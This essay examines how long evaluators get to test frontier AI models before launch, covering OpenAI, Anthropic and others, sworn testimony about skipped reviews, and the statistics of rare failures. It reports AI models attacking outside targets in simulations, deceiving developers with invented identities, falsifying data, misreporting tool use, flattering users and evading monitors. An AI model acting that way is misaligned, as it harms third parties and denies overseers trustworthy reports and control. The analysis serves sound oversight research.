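Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than those 12 days. Declining was more honest than giving a weak reassurance, but it also meant that Anthropic launched the model without a conclusion from an evaluator it had brought in to look for deception.

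Testers can also run out of time because the lab changes something near the end. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI addressed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI replied that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer concluded that nobody knew whether the model was safe to release, since the public had only OpenAI's word. That goes somewhat too far, because OpenAI had evidence, though AISI, which has no commercial interest in the launch, could not confirm it.

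Outside evaluators have had longer access when their work isn't tied to a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents inside the labs act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for an assessment that covered four weeks. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, which is longer than any evaluator in the table had with an Anthropic model before release. Such work can uncover problems that evaluators don't have time to find in a launch-week test, but it does not delay a release, and it may not cover the next model released to the public.

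Evaluators sometimes publish their findings before the public can use a model. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, nearly two weeks before OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available.

### GPT-6 Astra, from the pause to the UK findings

Astra is the launch for which outsiders can best reconstruct the dates, because OpenAI explained the delay while it was happening.

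- July and August 2026: after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Astra had no part in the attack.
- 6 August: after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities.
- 7 August: OpenAI announced this and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It planned to expand testing before any release and to slow development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
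- 18 August: the company explained the slowdown in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. A "significant number" of Astra workloads remained paused, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reported.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer than the rest.
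- 1 September: OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- 3 September: OpenAI began the rollout with a limited set of organisations and published the system card. Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans were to follow within days, according to The Next Web (2026).
- 28 September: AISI published a post on its finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

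OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it as Critical, but it had suspected that classification since 6 August and had spent the time in between on tests and protections. Citing only the two days would therefore give the wrong impression. Saying that OpenAI tested the model for four weeks after the first warning would also mislead, because staff spent part of those weeks strengthening safeguards and moving paused work onto more secure systems.

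Some of the individual tests give a better idea of the work involved. OpenAI's replacement hacking benchmark used software flaws disclosed between June and August, so staff must have finished it close to the release. In the expert-led tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. A single test of this kind can therefore take most of two days even when the model succeeds. OpenAI also estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. That is roughly 300 chips running day and night for the four weeks.

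Outside evaluators had much less time than OpenAI's staff. On 7 August the company promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations. Apollo then had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

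AISI ran a new test based on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it wrote malicious code as a contribution to an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, or made honest contributions first to gain their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

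Astra did much better in OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour, a simulation that placed tempting but forbidden systems close to a very hard hacking task. It made no attempt to attack them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests. The two tests used different situations, so neither result invalidates the other. AISI also warned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only systems it correctly identifies as fake, the 12% is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in the real world. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI wrote the card.

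OpenAI knew about AISI's main findings when it released Astra. It had described them in the system card, and the card's log of later changes does not list them as an addition. AISI published its post on 28 September, after the launch, so critics can't treat that date as when OpenAI learned of the problem. They can dispute OpenAI's judgement that Astra was more likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, and that monitoring would add a second layer of protection.

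AISI did run short of time on another question, whether people could reliably monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It found that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning gives monitors less to read. But AISI could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model would evade monitors. It also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to try.

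### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 two large developers released models well before publishing their safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Google said it had not published a report sooner because the March version was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

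A report may be late because the lab tested late or because staff were slow to write up finished tests. Outsiders can't tell which until the report appears, and meanwhile the public is already using the model. A late report also makes it harder to establish what the lab knew on launch day.

Reports can also leave out a version of the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing power for each answer. OpenAI had earlier explained that it did not repeat the safety tests for GPT-5 Pro because this was the same model on a different setting, so the existing results were "strong proxies". That argument is fair for refusals and everyday behaviour but weaker for dangerous capabilities, because extra computing power can itself elicit abilities that the standard setting does not show.

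OpenAI and Anthropic now normally publish a card when they launch a major model. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI published the full card and a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), in which it admitted that Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, the version of a card published on launch day may be less careful than later ones. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and clarified which of its alignment tests it had built only after training the model. Both points affect how much a reader should trust the results, and the earliest customers did not have them.

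It is harder to tell whether Google and xAI have changed their practice. Google and Meta took part in METR's exercise in early 2026, but xAI did not. Google's participation shows that it was willing to give an outside evaluator temporary access to its internal models, but not whether it will publish a safety report with its next launch.

### Are testing windows getting shorter?

The figures in the table measure different things, which explains most of the apparent drop from months for GPT-4 and GPT-4o to three days for Astra. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the start of recruitment. The two and a half months for GPT-4o cover a whole red-teaming programme, in which individual testers may have had the model for much less time. The three days for Astra are how long one organisation had access.

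It is fairer to compare the same evaluator's testing periods over time. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The periods grew longer in 2025 and then fell a little with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was an update to an existing line. AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Three periods are too few to show a trend, although the last is clearly the shortest. Apollo's access was short at both companies.

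The published figures support the claim that outside evaluators get short testing windows, judged against a standard of 20 business days, but they don't establish that these windows have been shrinking since 2024. The evidence that windows are shorter than in 2023 is stronger, but it rests largely on GPT-4, and nobody has published how long any single evaluator had access to that model.

Selective disclosure could create a false trend or hide a real one. Suppose a lab gives four evaluators 20, 15, 7 and 3 days with every model. If only the 20-day window becomes public one year and only the 3-day window the next, the published figure falls by 85% although the lab has changed nothing. Astra's row has this weakness because OpenAI gave the length of Apollo's access but no dates in its accounts of the work by SecureBio, the security firm Irregular and four red-teaming companies. Apollo's three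 days might be typical of the launch or the shortest access any evaluator had.

Readers can't simply correct for the bias in published testing windows, because labs and evaluators have different reasons for publishing them. A lab benefits from mentioning a long window, which makes its testing look thorough, while an evaluator has more reason to mention a short one, to warn readers not to rely too much on its results. If more evaluators have started adding such warnings, the average published window would get shorter even if actual access had improved.

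More frequent releases could also explain shorter testing windows without any decline in care, because an evaluator can reuse much of its earlier work when a new model is similar to the last one. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. But Apollo still thought it needed new experiments for Opus 4.6, so similarity doesn't always save time.

These comparisons cover only outside testers' access to models. Labs run most pre-release tests themselves, and they could have made that testing much longer or shorter since 2023 without changing the published figures.

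## What is the evidence that particular launches were rushed?

Labs publish few figures on internal testing, so claims that a particular launch was rushed depend mostly on what insiders have said. The best-known cases all concern OpenAI: its alleged bypassing of an internal review board in 2022 and 2023, and the launches of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Witnesses described the review board under oath, but most of the accusations about GPT-4o and o3 come from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

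### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. It appears to be the joint safety committee with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, described in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The Deployment Safety Board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Some press accounts of the firing refer to "the board" without saying which one, and conflate four different incidents.

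| Incident | Model | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told the directors that the safety committee had approved three changes, when it had approved one | GPT-4 (winter 2022) | Hagey, from insiders' accounts |
| Microsoft deployed a model in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it | A version of GPT-4 | Rosie Campbell, under oath; Hagey |
| OpenAI released a product without telling the directors | ChatGPT | Shivon Zilis, under oath |
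| Altman told Mira Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the Deployment Safety Board | GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, under oath; Ilya Sutskever, under oath but second-hand |

The sworn accounts come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, xAI. He claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge told the lawyers "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The court was not deciding whether OpenAI had tested any model properly.

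Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were reliably following its safety procedures, though she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk.

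If Campbell is right, Microsoft, a partner company, bypassed a required review by giving people a model before the review had taken place. Hagey makes a separate complaint, that Altman, as chief executive, should have told the directors supervising him about this and didn't.

Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) seems to place the India test after OpenAI had released GPT-4, but also describes it as the model's first use outside OpenAI's controlled environment. These can't both be true. If it was the first outside use, it came before the public launch in March 2023, which fits Campbell's description of a model still awaiting review. Her testimony doesn't establish how many people used the Indian version, whether anyone at OpenAI had agreed to the deployment, or what the Deployment Safety Board would have said.

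Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave the most direct evidence against Altman. In a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). After speaking to Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Her answer means that Altman's statement was false, but it doesn't rule out that he had misunderstood Kwon.

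Harrison Dupré does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The name comes from the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman. In October 2025 lawyers questioned him about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before the firing. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, called this "the Turbo matter" in her questions.

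Sutskever's testimony does not independently corroborate this. He testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time but had only "secondhand knowledge". He said that no later facts had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The screenshots could be stronger evidence than anyone's memory if they record what Altman and Kwon actually wrote.

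Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, to assume this was true. Schizer said that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, according to a trial report in Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. His answer to a hypothetical question is not evidence that Altman skipped the review. Murati's reported testimony is about what Altman told her before the review, and once she had checked with Kwon, she could insist on one.

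People sometimes cite Tasha McCauley, a former director, in support of these accusations. In the parts of her deposition that Piedmont Exedra covered, she spoke about Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, not about a particular launch. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. These doubts help explain why the directors fired Altman and why they might have taken Murati's complaint seriously, but they aren't evidence of how OpenAI tested GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

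Zilis, another former director, said that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that the release of ChatGPT went ahead "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She was complaining that OpenAI had not told the directors, and in that article she does not accuse it of testing ChatGPT too little. She now works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her account would be stronger with support from someone else.

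At the trial, OpenAI mostly challenged the motives behind the suit and the quality of the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported its argument that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. According to TechCrunch, its lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Eddy's questions to Sutskever showed how much of his memo relied on what Murati had said. These are reasonable points about how far to trust the witnesses, but none contradicts Campbell's account of India or Murati's account of what Altman told her.

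Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to damage OpenAI. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times. She called her criticism of him "completely management related". A witness trying to portray OpenAI as reckless about safety would probably not have said that, so her account is more naturally read as a complaint about a difficult boss that happens to involve a safety procedure.

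### GPT-4o: a week of testing and a party

In July 2024, two months after GPT-4o launched, the Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety testing into about a week to meet its launch date. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which retold the story the following year, OpenAI had also sent out invitations to a launch party before the safety team ran its tests. "They planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch," one source said, and "We basically failed at the process." People suing OpenAI over injuries have since repeated the one-week claim.

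OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. It did not dispute the one-week figure for the length of the testing.

The week is hard to reconcile with the roughly two and a half months of outside red-teaming that OpenAI's system card implies, unless the week covered only part of the testing, such as the final assessment of catastrophic risks, and the red-teaming had started much earlier on unfinished versions. In that case, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for longer than a week overall, but the people who had to do the final part could still have had too little time.

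The launch party has attracted more attention than it deserves. A company has to book venues and prepare marketing before it launches a product, and it can do that while still intending to cancel if the tests go badly. The invitations are some evidence that managers expected the model to pass, and that expectation puts pressure on testers who would have to disappoint everyone. But the more important question is whether anyone could have moved the date, and outsiders would learn far more about that from an email asking for another week, and the reply to it, than from the invitations.

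The source's remark about failing "at the process" could be more serious than the one-week figure, because it suggests that OpenAI broke its own procedure. In May 2024, the month of the launch, OpenAI stated publicly that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations before deployment. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, cited that statement in a letter to Altman. OpenAI followed this part of the procedure if the group received its report on GPT-4o and made a recommendation in time, even if the people who wrote the report were tired. If the report came after the decision to launch, the group's review could not have influenced that decision.

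The published accusation doesn't show which of these happened. To tell, an outsider would need to know when the Safety Advisory Group received the report, which planned tests staff hadn't finished, and whether a manager overruled any objections. Neither the accusation nor OpenAI's short denial includes any of this information.

### o3: days instead of months

On 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person familiar with the testing of o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. This person called the current approach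 "reckless" and blamed it on demand for a faster release.

The report has eight sources, so it is unlikely to be one unhappy tester's grievance. That many sources support its general claim about days, but not every detail. Not all the named critics had inside knowledge of o3, either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had already left OpenAI, was giving an opinion about the industry when he complained that no law required labs to tell the public what their models could do, and that "they're all in a rush", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

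The contrast between a few days for o3 and six months for GPT-4, which retellings of the report usually lead with, is weaker than it looks. The six months included work on the model itself, which Fortune (2023) described as fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. METR had at least 15 days with o3, so although some testers may well have had only a few days, not every group did.

The critics have stronger and more specific evidence from GPT-4's testing. According to Windows Central, someone familiar with the testing told the Financial Times that testers had found dangerous capabilities two months in. A team with a week would have missed them unless it had better tools or already knew where to look. Without knowing what the capabilities were, an outsider can't judge how likely a faster method would have been to catch them.

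OpenAI defended the shorter testing as more efficient, because it had automated some of the tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI thus accepted that testing had become faster and disputed only that it had become worse. Its defence is convincing for tests that a program can run, such as thousands of known questions about viruses, but less convincing for work in which a specialist tries an attack, studies the answer and thinks of a better one, because that still takes a person's time.

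The Financial Times report also covered two complaints that more testing time alone would not have fixed. One was that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints rather than the finished models. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Test results for both versions would settle the point, but OpenAI's reply did not include them.

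The other complaint was about fine-tuning, extra training that testers can use to find out how much a model could help with, say, a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to such tests but, according to the newspaper, had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model from the same series, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biological task but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

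The fine-tuning complaint deserves more weight than the "just days" line because readers can check part of it against OpenAI's own publications without trusting an anonymous source. OpenAI's answer that no industry standard required the tests somewhat misses the point, since the company may still have promised them. Whether it broke a promise depends on the exact wording of the commitment, particularly whether it covered every new model or only models that seemed dangerous enough to need the extra work.

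This complaint also became less precise as other outlets repeated it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not applied one expensive method to its newer models. City AM reported that some researchers said the company was "no longer rigorously testing" for risks such as biological weapons. A reader of City AM's version could conclude that OpenAI had stopped testing for these risks altogether, a much more serious charge that The Decoder's more detailed summary doesn't support.

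### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below puts named witnesses who spoke under oath above anonymous ones. It also gives weight to independent support and to anything the company conceded.

| Rank | Claim | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before review | Campbell, under oath; Hagey's insiders | Microsoft made the deployment, and Campbell thought the risk was small |
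| 2 | Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati, under oath, about her own conversation | He may have been mistaken, and the claim does not show that the model skipped review |
| 3 | Testers of o3 had only days | Eight anonymous people; OpenAI conceded faster testing | METR had at least two weeks |
| 4 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week | Anonymous people; OpenAI conceded a stressful launch | Outside red-teaming seems to have lasted much longer |
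| 5 | Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | A lawyer's contention at trial | Sutskever did not know, and Murati's reported testimony does not say so |

The order of the top two is debatable. Murati's evidence is more direct, because she took part in the conversation she described. Campbell's ranks higher here because it concerns a deployment that actually took place and Hagey's reporting supports it. Murati's account shows at most that Altman gave her a wrong reason for skipping a review, and someone in her position could still have made sure the review happened.

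The o3 report ranks above the GPT-4o report mainly because OpenAI accepted that its testing had become faster for o3 and explained why, while for GPT-4o it accepted only that people had been under stress. The GPT-4o sources make a more precise claim, however, and the GPT-4o report would move to the top of the table if one of them repeated that claim under oath with a calendar to support it.

The evidence that OpenAI skipped reviews is stronger than the evidence that it gave its testers too few days. Sworn testimony from 2026 about events in 2022 and 2023 supports the claim that OpenAI has sometimes treated its review procedure as optional, but Campbell and Murati gave no figure for how long OpenAI had tested anything. The claim about testing time relies on anonymous sources and on replies from the company that concede part of what those sources said. People often mistakenly use the testimony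 to make newspaper reports about later launches look stronger than they are.

An anonymous source may still be right. People still employed at a lab risk their jobs by speaking, and they usually know more about a recent launch than someone who left two years before. They rank lower because outsiders can't check what they saw, whether they had a grudge, or whether two of them got the story from the same colleague. Sutskever's memo shows that even a careful senior insider may be repeating someone else's account. The memo was long and detailed, but its claim about GPT-4 Turbo was based on what one other person had told him.

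### Is OpenAI worse, or just better documented?

The comparable evidence about other labs comes mainly from documents, and some of it is quite strong. Anthropic admitted that its fixed testing schedule had led to rushed work. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because the admission went against Anthropic's own interest, but it did not concern a particular launch. Anthropic also acknowledged that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked at short notice, which is the closest this evidence comes to a complaint about a launch.

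In 2025, Google and xAI published safety reports late, but that doesn't show whether the testing was late too. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, agreed in testimony that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He also admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. This suggests that he was not closely involved in xAI's safety reporting, but it doesn't show how many days his staff spend on testing.

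There is more public evidence about OpenAI than about other labs, partly because of events that had little to do with how well it tested its models. The directors' plan to fire Altman led Sutskever to collect screenshots for his memo. Musk's lawsuit then forced former executives and directors to answer questions under oath, and the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. Without the lawsuit, Murati might never have publicly described her conversation with Altman. A lab that had behaved the same way, but had kept its chief executive and stayed out of court, would appear to have a much better record.

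The few figures that allow a direct comparison don't show that the other labs give testers more time than OpenAI does. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about a week in early 2025. A couple of months later, it had at least twice as long with OpenAI's o3, the model whose launch prompted the "just days" report. A comparison of one evaluator's work on two models can't show that OpenAI tests more carefully than Anthropic, but it makes it hard to infer that a lab gives its testers more time from the fact that fewer of them have complained to a newspaper.

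The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because staff at some labs are probably freer to speak than others and reporters are probably more interested in some labs than others. The public therefore doesn't know how much time Google, Anthropic and xAI gave their own staff before most launches. xAI probably deserves the benefit of the doubt least, given its late report on Grok 4 and Campbell's low opinion of its approach, though she was speculating and had worked for a competitor.

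## What does more testing time find, and what does it miss?

The disputes over GPT-4o and o3 were mostly about whether testers had days or weeks. Extra time helps testers find rare failures and build new tests, but it does little to correct a weak method.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails at random in a fraction p of its uses. A single trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that testers see at least one failure is what remains:

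1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, testers have only about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure in 1,000 trials. They need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the failure rate.

| How often the model fails | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 trials | In 30,000 trials | In 1 million trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
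|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% | Almost 100% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 30 million |

By the same arithmetic, testers who see no failures in 1,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about once in 330 uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. If a model fails once in 10,000 requests, a billion requests would produce about 100,000 failures of a kind that a 1,000-prompt test would probably have missed.

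Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a way to forecast such failures from small tests. Because even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may occasionally succeed, they estimated how often each prompt would produce a harmful answer if sent repeatedly, expressed as a probability p. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score fell roughly along a straight line as that score rose. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that later prompts resemble the ones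 in the test.

A lab that needs more trials doesn't necessarily need more days, since it can run them in parallel on more computers. If the number of trials were all that mattered, a well-funded lab could test thoroughly very quickly.

### Why test prompts are a poor sample of real use

The formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from the situations the model will meet after launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs mostly test with prompts that people wrote by hand, generated artificially or chosen for their difficulty. If a failure occurs only in situations that the test set leaves out, its rate in testing will be zero, however many trials the lab runs.

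Choosing prompts deliberately can also make a test more sensitive than random sampling would. A specialist who suspects a weakness might find in ten attempts a failure that ordinary users would encounter once in a million prompts. But this works only for failures that someone has thought to look for, and the formula overstates how well a test detects the rest.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried testing on real conversations instead. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four launches in the GPT-5 series. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the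 time. For the types that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Even this method badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The team attributes most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. By the formula, 10,000 real conversations would have had a 97% chance of including at least one case, compared with 16% for 10,000 simulated ones. A tester who assumed that the simulation matched real use would have been far too confident in a clean result.

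### Work that more computers can't speed up

Some testing takes days or weeks because each step depends on the one before. In expert red-teaming, each specialist needs time to learn how the model behaves, and adding more specialists doesn't shorten that time. In elicitation, testers often have to study the model's mistakes before they discover that a tool or prompt is limiting the model's performance.

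A lab has to fix a fault before it can test the fix. If retraining takes three days and retesting takes two, a lab can complete two rounds in ten days, however many computers it owns. With more time, testers can also repeat a test, which can correct a result that made the model look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues list fewer false alarms among the benefits of giving outside evaluators more time and access.

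GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work, according to an anonymous source cited by Windows Central. Finding them may not have taken two months of effort, because the testers may have spent the first weeks on other subjects or on building the tests they needed. A team testing a similar model today could reuse those tests and might find the same problem on the first day, but it would have no tests to reuse for a capability that no earlier model had.

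Experiments with human participants are the hardest to fit into a launch schedule. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped 153 people with little laboratory experience do tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, and the staff who judged their results did not know who was in which group. The study would have been hard to shorten because one task required participants to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth.

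Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

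The eight-week trial did not settle whether access to AI made people more likely to complete the central sequence. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete it. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had only four hours of instruction in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more practised users might have got more help.

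AI companies kept releasing models during the trial and after it. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers caution against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

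Waiting for this trial before releasing o3 would have delayed the model by most of a year. The trial is more useful as a check on quicker tests. Models had done very well on written biology questions but did not provide a clear advantage in the laboratory. In this case, the longer study made the models look less dangerous than the quick tests did, which is a counterexample to critics' assumption that more testing would always have revealed more danger.

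### The sycophancy update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a model can pass its tests because nobody tested for the relevant problem. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong when the company combined several changes to a model that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes appear to have weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new model did well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users.

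Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release process had no test for it, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

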